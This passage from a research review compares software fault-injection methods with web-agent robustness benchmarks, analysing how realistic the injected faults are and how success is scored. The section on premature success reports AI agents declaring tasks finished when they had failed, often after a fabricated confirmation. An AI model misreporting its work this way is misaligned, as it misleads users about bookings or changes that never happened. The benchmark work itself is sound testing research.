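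According to *ProFIPy*, programming mistakes vary with the programming language, the maturity of the system, and the developers' expertise and working methods. Natella and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, the Mozilla programs and the Apache web server. The largest group was code that didn't do what its programmers intended, for example because it missed a special case. In an experiment published in 2000, a bit-flipping tool could not reproduce about 44% of a set of real software faults.

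### Fault models built from recorded bugs

In the 1990s, IBM researchers began to classify the bugs behind customers' failures. Several classes in their scheme, Orthogonal Defect Classification, are useful for fault injection. Assignment faults set a value wrongly or not at all, and checking faults omit a test of a condition or get it wrong. Interface faults are mistakes in calling other code, and algorithm faults require the programmer to rewrite a procedure. Natella and colleagues report that algorithm faults make up about 40% of bugs in both commercial and open-source software, with assignment and checking faults at about 20% each. A tester who has no bug records can use these proportions.

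Christmansson and Chillarege (1996), in *Generation of an Error Set that Emulates Software Faults*, used field data from one release of a large IBM operating system to generate a set of errors. They injected errors instead of faults to avoid waiting for a dormant fault to become active. Each error had a type, a location and a condition that triggered it. The mix of error categories was similar to that in Tandem's Guardian90 operating system, so an error profile from one product may apply to others of the same kind.

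Duraes and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, changed the program's code instead. Their technique, G-SWFIT, draws on patches that developers of open-source programs published after release. A patch shows the faulty code and the correction, so reversing it gives a fault to inject. Duraes and Madeira collected 668 faults. *Definition of Software Fault Emulation Operators*, an earlier paper on the same approach, sorted faults by the program construct that contained the mistake and found that many fell into a few well-defined classes.

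Each class became an operator, a rule for changing code. One operator deletes a function call, another deletes an "if" and the statements it controls, and another passes the wrong variable to a function. Other rules keep the changes plausible. For example, the injector deletes an "if" only when it controls at most five statements, because programmers rarely forget larger blocks. According to *ProFIPy*, 13 fault types cover 60% of the sampled bugs.

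That 60% estimates assumption coverage, at least for fault types, and it may be somewhat high. Duraes and Madeira selected the types because they were common in these bugs, so a fresh sample might fit less well. The estimate also depends on access to source code and patches. A web tester could build a similar catalogue from open-source shops and booking systems, but not from commercial sites that keep their repairs private.

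### Faults that testing would have caught

A benchmark can inject a realistic type of fault in an unrealistic place, such as a main Confirm button that developers would have tested before release.

*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013) tested how well injected faults represent real ones, using more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. The researchers injected faults with G-SWFIT and ran regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. The tests consistently detected as many as 72% of the injected faults. The researchers judged these faults unrepresentative of residual faults, the bugs that remain in software after testing, because developers would have found and removed them.

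The criterion needs a cut-off, but there is no obvious place to set it. A fault that makes 95 of 100 tests fail would not survive testing, and one that makes a single test fail might. Natella's thesis, which covers the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL and the operating system RTEMS, therefore gives the share of representative faults for a range of cut-offs. The share also depends on the system and its tests. In an earlier study of one database, *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010) injected over 40,000 faults, ran 2 million tests, and concluded that only 15% of the faults were unlikely to escape testing.

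The share of representative faults varied across files and functions, so the 2013 study proposed choosing injection locations automatically. The method uses measures of code complexity to predict where faults are likely to remain hidden. Two useful measures are the number of lines in a function and its fan-out, the number of other functions it calls. Natella tried decision trees, which learn from functions with known test results, and clustering, which groups functions with similar measurements.

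A fault that survives the tests could reach users, but its survival doesn't show whether programmers make that mistake, or how often. The criterion is also a poor guide to faults that don't come from the site's code. A server that drops submissions under heavy load may pass every regression test because the tests run on a lightly loaded machine. For web benchmarks, the filter makes sense for broken buttons and wrong dates but would wrongly discard many overloads and network faults.

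### What a bug looks like from outside

A web agent receives what a site sends to the browser, much as a program receives only the data that a software library returns. Experiments with faulty libraries are therefore the closest parallel in software engineering to testing an agent on a faulty website.

Testers often imitate a faulty library by injecting errors at its interface, such as returning an error code or flipping a bit in the returned data. In *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014) checked whether bugs produce errors like these. They put 2,957 faults into the code of three widely used libraries: SQLite (a database), Libxml2 (which reads and writes structured documents) and Libbzip2 (which compresses files).

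For each fault, the researchers ran a program that used the library and recorded every value the library wrote to memory that the program could access. They compared this record with one from a fault-free run and treated any wrong, missing or extra value as an interface error. They counted only the first library call that differed, because later differences might come from the program's reaction to the bad data.

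In 61.8% of the runs, the fault neither changed the program's output nor corrupted data at the interface. Between 50% and 60% of the faults that did corrupt interface data affected much more than 8 bytes, the largest unit that the processor handled at once. The median was between 50 and 110 bytes, depending on the library, so flipping a single bit represents these faults poorly.

Error codes alone also imitated library faults poorly. When a library returned a wrong value, it had also corrupted memory in 75.2% of cases (73 of 132 for Libxml2 and all 106 for the other two libraries). Many failures involved no wrong return value. In SQLite, Lanzaro and colleagues found only 22.5% as many wrong return values as failures, so a program that checked only return values would have missed most of the failures.

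The "actual" errors in the paper's title came from bugs the researchers injected into the code, because mature libraries such as SQLite have too few recorded bugs to study. The comparison therefore depends on these code changes behaving like real mistakes. Lanzaro and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that they do, but one of the direct comparisons they describe covered only 12 known faults and 24 code changes in a small safety-critical program.

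Natella and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger scale, with 10,287 faults in ten C and C++ programs that included file compression, path-finding and video encoding. They placed faults only in code that the workload ran, favoured functions likely to contain undetected bugs and kept to the usual proportions of defect classes. Faults corrupted interface data in 31.8% of all runs, or 55.6% of runs in which the fault had a visible effect. The true rate lies between the two, because some of the code changes with no visible effect may not have been faults. The rate across all runs ranged from 12.8% for a program that plays Go to 71.5% for the path-finder.

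They also recorded whether the faulty component gave any warning, such as an error code or a forced stop. The table covers the runs with wrong data, a warning or both.

| Behaviour of the faulty component | Share of these runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong data without a warning | 45.8% |
| Wrong data with a warning | 16.0% |
| Warning without wrong data | 38.2% |

A tester who injects only error messages would imitate the last row and miss the other 61.8%. When a component warned about wrong data, it did so in the same call in 65.3% of cases and within ten calls in 86.4%. In the remaining cases the warning came much later, for instance at the end of a long loop.

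About 83% of the wrong values fitted a known pattern rather than being random. The largest group was numbers close to the correct one. Special values such as 0 and 1 were also common, while bit flips were rare. Faulty lists tended to have missing entries or wrong entries, but not both. Pointers tell a program where to find data, and wrong ones usually led to a valid location that held the wrong item.

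### What simple corruption misses

Suppose a bug on the restaurant's site moves every booking one day later. The user picks Friday, but the summary, the confirmation and the stored reservation all have Saturday, and no error message appears. A tester imitating this bug might replace the date in the summary with random characters. That fake fault would affect only one field, look obviously wrong and disappear on the next page. An agent could pass the test and still book the wrong day on the real site.

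To imitate the bug, the tester has to change several related values together, keep them plausible and decide whether a warning should appear. The change also has to persist. If the agent opens the list of bookings to check the date, a site with the real bug would show Saturday there too. If a script altered only the summary, the list would still show Friday, and the agent would recover using evidence that the real site would not provide.

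A fault's persistence matters more for agents than it did in the library experiments. The program made different calls after a fault in fewer than 1% of Natella and colleagues' runs, not counting runs that the fault cut short. The programs followed a fixed path and passed the bad data along. A web agent may go back, reload the page or search for a help page, and the faulty site has to respond sensibly to each action.

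Where a tester injects an error can also affect its realism. Natella and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons in which errors injected at a component's interface caused a different mix of failures than faults inside the component did. In one, errors injected into requests to the Linux kernel did not represent faults in device drivers, which sit several layers below. Web testers take a similar risk when they change a page in the browser to imitate a database fault.

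None of the percentages apply to websites, because they describe bugs in C and C++ programs running on one machine, while web faults also come from networks, overloaded servers and other companies' scripts. But web testers still can't assume that a fault will cause an obvious error. They could measure how common silent faults are by replaying the same sequence of clicks on a working copy and a broken copy of an open-source site and comparing the pages.

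### The faults that activate

Some injected faults activate far more often than others, so the faults that activate during an experiment can differ from the planned set, even if that set was well chosen. Van der Kouwe, Giuffrida and Tanenbaum (2014), in *Evaluating Distortion in Fault Injection Experiments*, call this difference distortion. An experiment with little distortion has high fidelity, meaning the activated faults still follow the fault model.

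They measured distortion in eleven programs without injecting any faults. As they compiled each program, they listed every place where each type of fault could go. They then ran the program on test inputs, at least 50 times in most comparisons, and counted how often it executed each block of code. They used these counts to work out which faults would activate and how many times.

Similar inputs exercised 74.1% of the code blocks in the compression program bzip2 but only 43.0% of those in a rival, gzip. A closer analysis of bzip2 showed that the tests reached 83.7% of the blocks for normal operation, 34.0% of those for damaged files, 15.2% of those for user errors and none of those for operating system errors. The tests therefore mostly missed error-handling code, where bugs are particularly likely to survive.

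In the code that ran, the mix of fault types also shifted toward mistakes in reading data from memory and away from mistakes in writing data. Some blocks ran far more often than others, so a fault in a busy loop might activate thousands of times while a fault elsewhere activated once. Blocks that few tests reached also ran less often in the tests that did reach them.

The same thing can happen with a booking agent. Suppose a tester plans 50 runs with a faulty Confirm button and 50 with a fault on the page for correcting a rejected phone number. The agent clicks Confirm in all of the first 50 runs but reaches the correction page in only 5 of the others. If it handles 40 of the 50 Confirm faults and 1 of the 5 correction faults, it handles 41 of the 55 activated faults, or about 75%. But if users encounter the two faults equally often, the right figure is 50%, the average of 80% and 20%.

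Stratified weighting corrects the average but cannot make up for the missing runs. With only 5 activated faults in one stratum, the margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points, compared with 8 if all 100 had activated. The tester would do better to choose tasks that lead to the correction page, such as ones that give the agent a phone number in a format the site rejects. Van der Kouwe and colleagues similarly recommend including incorrect inputs and adjusting the planned faults until the activated ones match the model.

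Two agents can also face different mixes of faults in the same benchmark because they take different routes. To compare how well they handle faults, a tester should report results for each fault type and how many times each agent activated it.

### Faults written by language models

A fixed list of operators can't produce a mistake that its designers didn't include, whereas a language model can write a new fault to suit the code it is given. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* compares the two approaches on OpenStack. ProFIPy generated the rule-based faults. Two language models for code, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, generated the others after further training on 5,007 real bugs from Python projects. Each training example paired a correct function with the faulty version that developers had released.

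The models received a function and an instruction to inject one realistic fault. They had up to three attempts, and the researchers used the first result that was valid code and could run on the test system. Of the 122 runs, 66 were on Nova, the part of OpenStack that runs virtual machines, and 56 were on Cinder, which manages storage. Each run created a virtual machine, attached a storage volume and tried to use it. The researchers looked for error responses and log warnings, and checked whether the machine and volume worked.

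Some differences between the injectors could arise because they targeted different functions. The fairest comparison uses the 37 functions that all three injectors changed successfully, 20 of which were in Nova.

| Outcome on shared functions | ProFIPy | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault activated, of 37 | 34 | 36 | 37 |
| Visible or detected failure, of 37 | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| Nova service crashed at start-up, of 20 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
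| Nova reported success but left a faulty result, of 20 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The injectors caused failures at similar rates but of different kinds. ProFIPy's small changes more often let the service keep running, and the resulting errors more often spread to other components. The models tended to rewrite more of the function, which could stop the service from starting. The samples are small. For example, DeepSeek caused crashes in 6 of its 21 Nova runs (95% interval: 14% to 50%).

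The experiment compared the injectors with each other and not with failures in the field, so it can't show which mix of faults is more realistic. The crashes are still a reason to doubt that training on real bugs guarantees a realistic set of faults. The models were trained only on bugs that had escaped testing, yet a basic test would catch a service that won't start. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* did not filter the faults with regression tests. Filtering them that way would probably have removed many of the crashes.

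One of Qwen's faults shows why the method of detection matters. OpenStack reported that it had attached a storage volume, but the volume was unusable, and the failure showed up only when data was written and read. A booking benchmark that relied on the site's confirmation page would record a similar failure as a success.

### Faults built from bug reports

Another approach starts from one reported bug and tries to inject something similar. Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues (2020), in *IBIR*, built a tool that takes a program's source code and a bug report in ordinary language. It ranks the statements in the code by how closely their wording matches the report, then works down the ranking, applying repair templates in reverse until it has produced the requested number of faults. For example, if a template repairs bugs by adding a statement, the reversed version removes one.

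Khanfir and colleagues tested IBIR on 157 real bugs from two Java projects, Lang and Math. Their baseline was mutation testing, which makes small changes throughout a program to see whether its tests notice. To compare an injected fault with a real one, they looked at which tests each of them caused to fail. If the real bug fails a tests, the injected fault fails b, and c tests fail in both cases, the similarity score is

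c / √(a × b).

The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical results. If the real bug makes 4 tests fail, the injected fault makes 9 fail, and 3 tests fail in both cases, the score is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5.

With 100 injected faults per bug, IBIR's best match had a median score of 0.58, compared with 0 for random changes. A stricter criterion was coupling, which requires every test that caught the injected fault to also catch the real bug. IBIR produced at least one coupled fault for about 16% of the bugs with 5 injections and 36% with 100. Random changes did so for less than 1%, even with 100 injections.

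Much of IBIR's advantage came from where it placed its faults. The random changes could land anywhere in the project, and their average similarity was 0.002, compared with 0.166 for IBIR. When Khanfir and colleagues confined both methods to the class (a unit of Java code) that contained the real bug, the averages were 0.114 and 0.240, so the ratio between them fell from about 80 to about 2. The second comparison left out cases in which IBIR could not produce enough faults, but the drop is too large to dismiss. This result agrees with the evidence from regression tests that location matters a great deal.

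A further experiment came closest to testing what a benchmark needs, which is for results on injected faults to predict results on real ones. For each bug, Khanfir and colleagues drew 50 random subsets of the project's tests and checked whether the subsets that caught the real bug also caught significantly more injected faults than those that missed it. This was true for 80 of the 157 bugs with IBIR's faults and for 21 with random changes. For about half the bugs, then, even IBIR's faults did not clearly indicate which tests would catch the real bug.

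The web version of this experiment would start with a bug report such as "Confirm does nothing after I change the date". A tester would reproduce the bug on a copy of the site, inject several imitations of it, and run a range of agents on the original and the imitations. The imitations would be useful if the agents that handled them also handled the original. Two other injection tools, MCP-Injector and PHOEBE, also draw on records of real incidents.

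### Which checks worked, and with what data

Each check caught a different kind of mismatch, and most of them needed access to the program's code.

| Check | Result | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Match fault types to published patches | 13 types cover 60% of sampled bugs | 668 faults with their corrections |
| Discard faults that regression tests catch | Up to 72% of injected faults were unrepresentative | Source code, the developers' tests and a great many runs |
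| Compare interface data with a fault-free run | Bit flips and error codes missed common effects of bugs | Source code and runs that repeat exactly |
| Count which faults would activate | Activated faults differed in type and location from planned ones | Source code and realistic inputs, but no bug records |
| Compare injected faults with known bugs | Coupled faults for 36% of bugs | Bug reports, source code and tests that reveal each bug |

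Counting activated faults is the easiest check for web agents, because testers control the benchmark site and can log each time an agent triggers a fault. Regression tests and page comparisons would work on open-source sites that testers can run themselves. Comparing injected faults with known bugs is the most direct check, and it requires a collection of reproducible website faults.

None of these checks measures how often users encounter each fault, so the weights in the coverage formula still have to come from records of live sites. Patch counts can't supply these weights, because a bug that affected ten thousand bookings counts the same as one that affected three.

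## Web-agent experiments: what perturbation benchmarks inject and find

Designers of web-agent benchmarks have mostly worked without records of faults on live sites, so they chose the types, rates and severities of their faults in other ways. StressWeb, WAREX, BreakingWeb and RealGUINoise are four recent benchmarks that disturb a website while an agent is using it. All four papers describe their disturbances as realistic.

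### What the four benchmarks inject

Bai and colleagues built StressWeb by writing 149 tasks and then having an AI system generate ten websites that supported them. People checked the sites and made small corrections. Each agent attempts every task in a clean condition and under six perturbations. The table gives the share of checkpoints that agents passed and the number of steps they took, averaged over eight models. A checkpoint is a milestone within a task, such as a correctly filled field.

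| Condition | What changes | Checkpoints passed | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% | 62 |
| Page-code noise | Broken-up text, hidden or decoy elements and encoded content in the DOM | 49.9% | 64 |
| Visual distortion | Resized text, rotated and shifted elements | 45.8% | 64 |
| Action failure | Clicks and text entries fail at random, with probability 0.35 | 46.2% | 67 |
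| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task, with varying prompts and ways to dismiss them | 43.0% | 73 |
| Explained remapping | Some single clicks become double clicks, with a notice on the page | 31.3% | 87 |
| Unexplained remapping | Some single clicks become double clicks, with no notice | 26.2% | 91 |

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds faults to existing benchmarks. It puts a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, between the agent's browser and the website. Because websites encrypt their traffic, the proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the site, and decrypts each message before passing it on. It can then delay a page, replace it with an error or leave it unchanged. The tester doesn't have to change the code of the agent or the benchmark.

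WAREX changes an agent's environment when it returns an error page instead of a shop page, so Bai and colleagues are wrong to describe it as a framework that analyses repeated runs but cannot manipulate the environment.

Kara and colleagues injected three types of fault. For a network error, the proxy waits 10 seconds and then delivers an error page instead of the content. For a server error, it returns the code 500. For a JavaScript failure, it holds back the page's scripts for 10 seconds, so that some buttons are missing or do nothing.

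*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* presents BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven self-hosted sites, including email, shopping and travel sites. Its designers inject each fault where the real one would arise, whether in the site's content, the server's data, the network traffic or the page in the browser. A network fault imitated inside the page would lack real network timing, and a program on the network could not hide a button.

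*PrimBench*, the documentation for what appears to be an earlier version of BreakingWeb, describes the mechanisms in more detail. In one example, the server rejects the first two attempts to star an email but would accept a third. In another, an almost invisible layer blocks clicks until the user presses Escape. A form also saves a date one day earlier than the user entered, which closely resembles a booking bug that silently stores the wrong day.

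In RealGUINoise, Wu and colleagues disturbed saved copies of pages from real sites, including Google, the BBC and Amazon, and also five open-source Android apps. They sorted the disturbances into four categories. Visual noise includes consent banners and shrunken text, and temporal noise includes slow loading and sudden redirects. Behavioural noise changes how the page responds, for example by showing a menu only while the pointer hovers over it. Logical noise makes the content ambiguous or misleading.

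| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| StressWeb | 149 | GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, GLM-4.6V, Qwen3-VL | 100 |
| WAREX | 660, 112 and 643 on three existing benchmarks | Mainly GPT-4o | 20 to 30 |
| BreakingWeb | 519 | Mainly GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 | 40 |
| RealGUINoise | 172 on websites, 35 on phones | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 |

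### Where the faults came from

Bai and colleagues cite research on slow responses, shifting layouts and pop-ups to justify the types of fault they inject. They set the severities themselves, at what they call a moderate level, and acknowledge that the perturbations are abstractions of more complex behaviour. The failure probability of 0.35 is higher than a real shop's site could sustain without soon losing its customers. A person needs about seven steps for a StressWeb task, so the chance that all seven would work the first time is 0.65⁷, or 5%.

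Kara and colleagues took their fault types from field studies of web failures published between 2005 and 2011. Their tool lets the tester inject a fault at a given address, at every third visit to a page, or at random a set number of times per task. A tester with measured fault rates could enter them, but the published experiments don't use any. BreakingWeb could also use measured data. According to *PrimBench*, one of BreakingWeb's delay settings takes the median, 95th percentile and 99th percentile of response times, which many site operators record.

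BreakingWeb includes a fault only if it is repeatable, detectable by the agent, recoverable with a limited number of extra actions, aimed mainly at one kind of behaviour, and realistic. A fault counts as realistic if it belongs to a class that occurs on real sites, such as slow networks or temporary server errors, however common or rare that class is.

The rule about recovery also narrows the fault model. BreakingWeb leaves out real faults such as an outage that lasts all afternoon, because no agent could complete a booking during one. This makes sense for a test of skill, but an estimate of how many tasks will fail on real sites would have to include unrecoverable faults.

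Wu and colleagues say that they sampled noise patterns "commonly observed in real-world device environments". In an appendix they explain what each type imitates, such as an intrusive video advertisement or poor typography, but not how often it occurs. The number of types is also unclear, since the paper gives 42 but the appendix lists 39 for websites and 7 for phones, 46 in total.

Wu and colleagues compare RealGUINoise with 15 other benchmarks that take the same approach, including GUI-Robust (static examples of seven types of anomaly), D-GARA (five types on Android phones) and AgentHijack (nine types of configurable corruption on desktop computers). They record whether each benchmark's disturbances are common and realistic, but not their measured frequency.

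None of the four main benchmarks weights faults by how often they occur on real sites. WAREX comes closest, since its fault types at least trace back to field studies.

### What counts as success

BreakingWeb has the strictest test of success. Its evaluator compares the server's data before and after the run, so a false "Saved" message on the page does not affect the score. If the task is to mark five unread invoices as read, all five messages must have changed and no others. StressWeb's scripts check the state of the page after each action, which works for its six perturbations but would be less reliable if a site displayed a confirmation without storing anything.

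In RealGUINoise, GPT-5.5 evaluates each run from its recorded screenshots and actions. In a pilot study, its verdicts on task completion matched human judgments in 94% of cases. The benchmark uses saved pages with no working shop or bank backend, so it is better suited to testing disturbances of appearance and timing than lost data.

Wu and colleagues count a task as a success if any of its three runs succeeds, a measure called Pass@3. This measure tends to understate the effect of a fault. Suppose noise lowers an agent's chance of success on each run from 80% to 50%, a relative drop of 37.5%. If the runs are independent, Pass@3 falls from 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, a relative drop of 11.8%. A user who gives the agent one attempt at booking a table experiences the larger drop. Coverage is also the chance of handling a fault on one attempt, so Pass@3 doesn't measure it.

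The five web agents in RealGUINoise lost between 13.8% and 42.9% of their clean success rate. The largest drop in the study was 78.6%, for a phone agent called AppAgent, which completed 14 of 35 phone tasks (40%) in clean conditions and 3 (8.6%) with noise. Another phone agent fell from 14 tasks to 9. With so few tasks, either agent's drop could change a good deal if the experiment were repeated.

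Which agent ranks as more robust can depend on whether the drop in success rate is measured in percentage points or as a share of the clean success rate. In BreakingWeb, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.1% of tasks to 44.5%, a loss of 27.6 points, while GPT-5.4 mini fell from 33.1% to 15.2%, a loss of 17.9 points. GPT-5.4 mini lost fewer points but a larger share of its clean success rate, 54% compared with Gemini's 38%. Point drops make weak agents look more robust because they have fewer successes to lose.

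BreakingWeb also reports the share of tasks that an agent solved in the clean run and then failed in the perturbed run. This share averages 49.4% over the six main agents, and one minus it closely resembles coverage. However, each agent attempted a task only once in each condition, so the figure includes failures that would have happened without the perturbation. For example, an agent that succeeds on a task 80% of the time will fail about one in five repeat attempts even when no fault is injected.

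The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro give a rough idea of how much chance matters. It failed 41.7% of the tasks it had solved without perturbation, which is about 30% of all tasks. Its overall drop was only 27.6 points, so it must have solved another 2.5% of tasks under perturbation that it had failed without it. Making a site harder to use is unlikely to cause such improvements, so most of them were probably luck. Repeated runs without perturbation would show how many of the losses were also due to chance.

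Step limits also affect the scores. A pop-up that takes two actions to close uses a fifth of a ten-step limit but only 2% of a hundred-step limit. Under StressWeb's unexplained remapping, the average run lasted 91 of the 100 permitted steps, so many runs must have ended at the limit. An agent that runs out of steps might have completed the task despite the fault if it had been allowed more.

### Distorted pages and new click rules

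Agents coped fairly well with changes to a page's appearance. In StressWeb, page-code noise lowered their scores by an average of 4.0 points and visual distortion by 8.1. They received both a screenshot and the page's code, so when one was distorted they could use the other. Wu and colleagues also found that visual noise caused the smallest relative drop, 16.0%, compared with 23.1% for behavioural noise, 26.7% for logical noise and 35.3% for temporal noise.

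These category averages combine very different disturbances. Visual noise, for example, includes both greying and blurring the page, which had almost no effect on success, and embedding another webpage as a window inside the page, which stopped agents completely.

Wu and colleagues found that visual noise hurt several agents that choose elements from a list more than it hurt agents that click at screen coordinates. The reason may be that visual noise in RealGUINoise includes consent banners and embedded pages, which add elements to the page's code. Noise that only moved buttons should have the opposite effect, because a list of controls stays the same when a button moves. The agents also differ in many other respects, and Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory.

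Changed click rules caused the largest drops in StressWeb. When a single click only selected an item and a double click was needed to open it, the average score fell from 53.9% to 26.2%. In 96% of these runs the agent performed exactly the same action at least twice in a row, and in one run it did so 92 times. Repeating the click doesn't help, presumably because two clicks several seconds apart don't count as a double click.

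A notice on the page explaining the new rule raised the average by only five points, to 31.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each gained about ten points, but some agents gained almost nothing; GLM-4.6V, for example, gained 0.3 points. Discovering the rule was therefore only part of the difficulty.

Bai and colleagues conclude from these results that agents tolerate visual noise, have moderate trouble with unreliable execution and are highly vulnerable to changed rules. This ranking depends partly on the settings, because there is no common scale for comparing the severity of a 0.35 failure probability with that of an "intermediate" page rotation. If they had set the failure probability to 0.7 or tilted the buttons further, the ranking might have been different.

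The plausibility of the change also matters. StressWeb includes a file manager, and some web-based file managers open a folder on a double click, but a restaurant's Confirm button that needs one would be strange. The experiment is good evidence that these agents adapt poorly to an unfamiliar rule, but it can't show how many real bookings they would lose as a result.

### Failed actions and missing pages

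If each action fails with probability 0.35 and a person repeats it until it works, each step takes 1/0.65 = 1.54 attempts on average, and a seven-step task should take 10.8 attempts. Bai and colleagues' human testers needed 10.3, so they seem to have needed only to retry failed actions in this condition.

Agents met many more failures than people did because they took many more steps. If every step could fail, a run of 67 steps would include about 23 failed actions, compared with three or four for a person. The average score fell by only 7.7 points, so agents must have got past most of these failures, perhaps because they tend to repeat actions. But it is hard to tell from this drop how well an agent handles a single failed action, which a coverage estimate would need. A tester could measure this by injecting one failure per run and recording whether the agent noticed it.

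Faults that affect a whole page were harder for agents to handle. Kara and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on tasks from WebArena, REAL (copies of popular websites) and WebVoyager (live websites). They then repeated the runs with an added prompt telling the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Tasks from | No fault | Network error | Network error with prompt | Server error | Server error with prompt |
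|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, agents often responded to a network error by immediately reporting that the task was impossible, so these runs averaged 3.2 steps, compared with 12.6 without a fault. The prompt recovered part of the loss on WebArena, but there is no sign that it helped on REAL, where the network-error scores amount to five successes out of 112 tasks without the prompt and four with it.

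On WebVoyager, the prompt raised the success rate under network errors from 2% to 41%, close to its normal level. The agent was designed to go to Google whenever it met an error, and the prompt told it to refresh the page instead. The website, the fault and the model stayed the same. A coverage figure therefore depends on the whole agent, including its instructions, and a developer can change it quickly by editing them.

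The prompt also depends on the fault being brief. A benchmark with only brief faults would reward an agent that refreshes every time, regardless of how long real faults last. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the prompt helps on WebVoyager under server errors. The text gives a gain of 0.25%, but the results show a rise from 30% to 41%.

The same JavaScript fault can be more severe on one site than another. Kara and colleagues delayed five scripts per task on WebVoyager, which uses live websites, and saw no loss of task success. Live websites load many scripts, so five are a small share. The copies in WebArena and REAL have few scripts, and delaying some of them did much more damage. Applying the drop in success measured on a copy to the live site would therefore overestimate the harm.

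The software that controls the browser also mattered. Agents using Playwright began to perform worse when scripts arrived more than 5 seconds late, while agents using Selenium did so only after 30 seconds. A 10-second delay is therefore a severe fault for Playwright agents but nearly harmless for Selenium agents.

In the journal version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) added an experiment in which they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples of recovery from WAREX's faults. Its recovery rate improved by 88.9% in relative terms. This figure can't be interpreted without the starting rate, since a rise from 9% to 17% and a rise from 45% to 85% are both improvements of 88.9%.

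### Agents that report success too early

Agents often declared a task finished when it wasn't. In StressWeb, this happened even on clean sites and was worst under remapped clicks, where agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. BreakingWeb tested newer models and found the same problem. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the perturbed runs it declared finished had failed.

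A common cause is fabricated success, in which the server confirms a change but never stores it. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to a shop, received a false confirmation and stopped at the fifth step without opening the order to check its status. It had completed the same task in the clean run.

The main agents in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* read the page as text, and the paper classifies 75% of their failures as belief failures, in which the agent stops although a required change is missing. Getting stuck, typically by repeating an action that had no effect, accounted for 57% of failures among agents that saw only screenshots. Checking the result would help the text-based agents most, while many of the screenshot-only agents first need to find the right control.

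The same work singles out fabricated success as the source of many failures. It accounts for so many largely because the designers included it in so many runs. Fabricated success made up 16% of the six main agents' perturbed runs and caused about 17% of their failures. The agents failed 70% of the runs with this fault, compared with about 67% of all perturbed runs.

Silent failures belong in a benchmark. In the software experiments by Natella and colleagues, faulty components often passed on wrong data without a warning. But those experiments used C and C++ programs, so they don't show that one website fault in six should be a false confirmation. BreakingWeb gives false confirmations too much weight in its average if they are much rarer on real sites, and too little if they are more common.

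### How people do on the same sites

Human results help separate agents' weaknesses from faults that would stop anyone. Bai and colleagues' testers, computer science graduate students, passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions. With remapped clicks, they needed less than one extra step on average. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that the perturbations don't make the tasks fundamentally harder.

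In BreakingWeb's study of 140 tasks, people completed 76.4% of clean tasks and 66.4% of perturbed ones on the first attempt. Each person then repeated the same task under the same condition, and success rates rose to 80.7% on clean tasks and 75.0% on perturbed ones. BreakingWeb reports that perturbation lowered agents' success rates by three to five times as many points as it lowered people's on their second attempt.

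That comparison favours people, because they had just seen the fault and the agents had not. A fairer comparison uses people's first attempt, when they lost 10.0 points. The six agents lost an average of 22.9 points over the full set of tasks, a little over twice as much. The advantage of a second attempt is still interesting, because a person who uses the same booking site every month learns its quirks, while an agent with no memory can't.

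Human results can also help a tester judge which faults are likely to last on a real site. The owner has a strong reason to repair a fault that stops many paying customers, but one that people get around with an extra click may stay for years, and some agents will fail on it. Faults that are easy for people and hard for agents could therefore be more common on live sites than in a random sample of programming mistakes. None of these experiments measured that, but the possibility is a reason to keep such faults in a benchmark before anyone knows how common they are.

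### Whether a stress test has to be representative

Benchmark designers can reasonably reply that they did not aim to predict failure rates. Bai and colleagues call StressWeb diagnostic and present its conditions as what-if scenarios. *PrimBench* argues most directly that developers need more than a single score for finished tasks, because they can't tell from it whether the agent misread a product, believed a false confirmation or gave up after a brief server error. They can tell from separate scores for each kind of recovery, so the paper recommends the single score for ranking agents and the separate scores for training them.

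Fault frequencies matter much less when the purpose is to find an agent's weaknesses. A developer who learns that an agent never checks whether its changes were saved should fix that, whether false confirmations affect one booking in ten or one in ten thousand. Rare faults can also be expensive, for example when an agent pays twice. A demanding test also produces enough failures to study, while a test with realistic fault rates might need thousands of runs to produce a handful. Benso and Di Carlo similarly advise using hand-picked cases to find design flaws in hardware.

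The defence no longer works once someone averages the results or ranks agents by them. Any average has weights, and a benchmark's designers set them by deciding what to include. StressWeb's overall average weights its seven conditions equally, including the clean one. Two of the seven are remapped clicks, which therefore count for two sevenths of the score.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the effect, with overall averages of 43.7% and 43.6%. Sonnet did better on clean sites, distorted pages, page-code noise and pop-ups. Opus led by 0.2 points on failed actions and by larger margins on both kinds of remapping. Its 0.1-point overall lead is too small to mean anything with 149 tasks, but it comes mainly from remapping, so Sonnet should be ahead if remapped clicks are rare on real sites.

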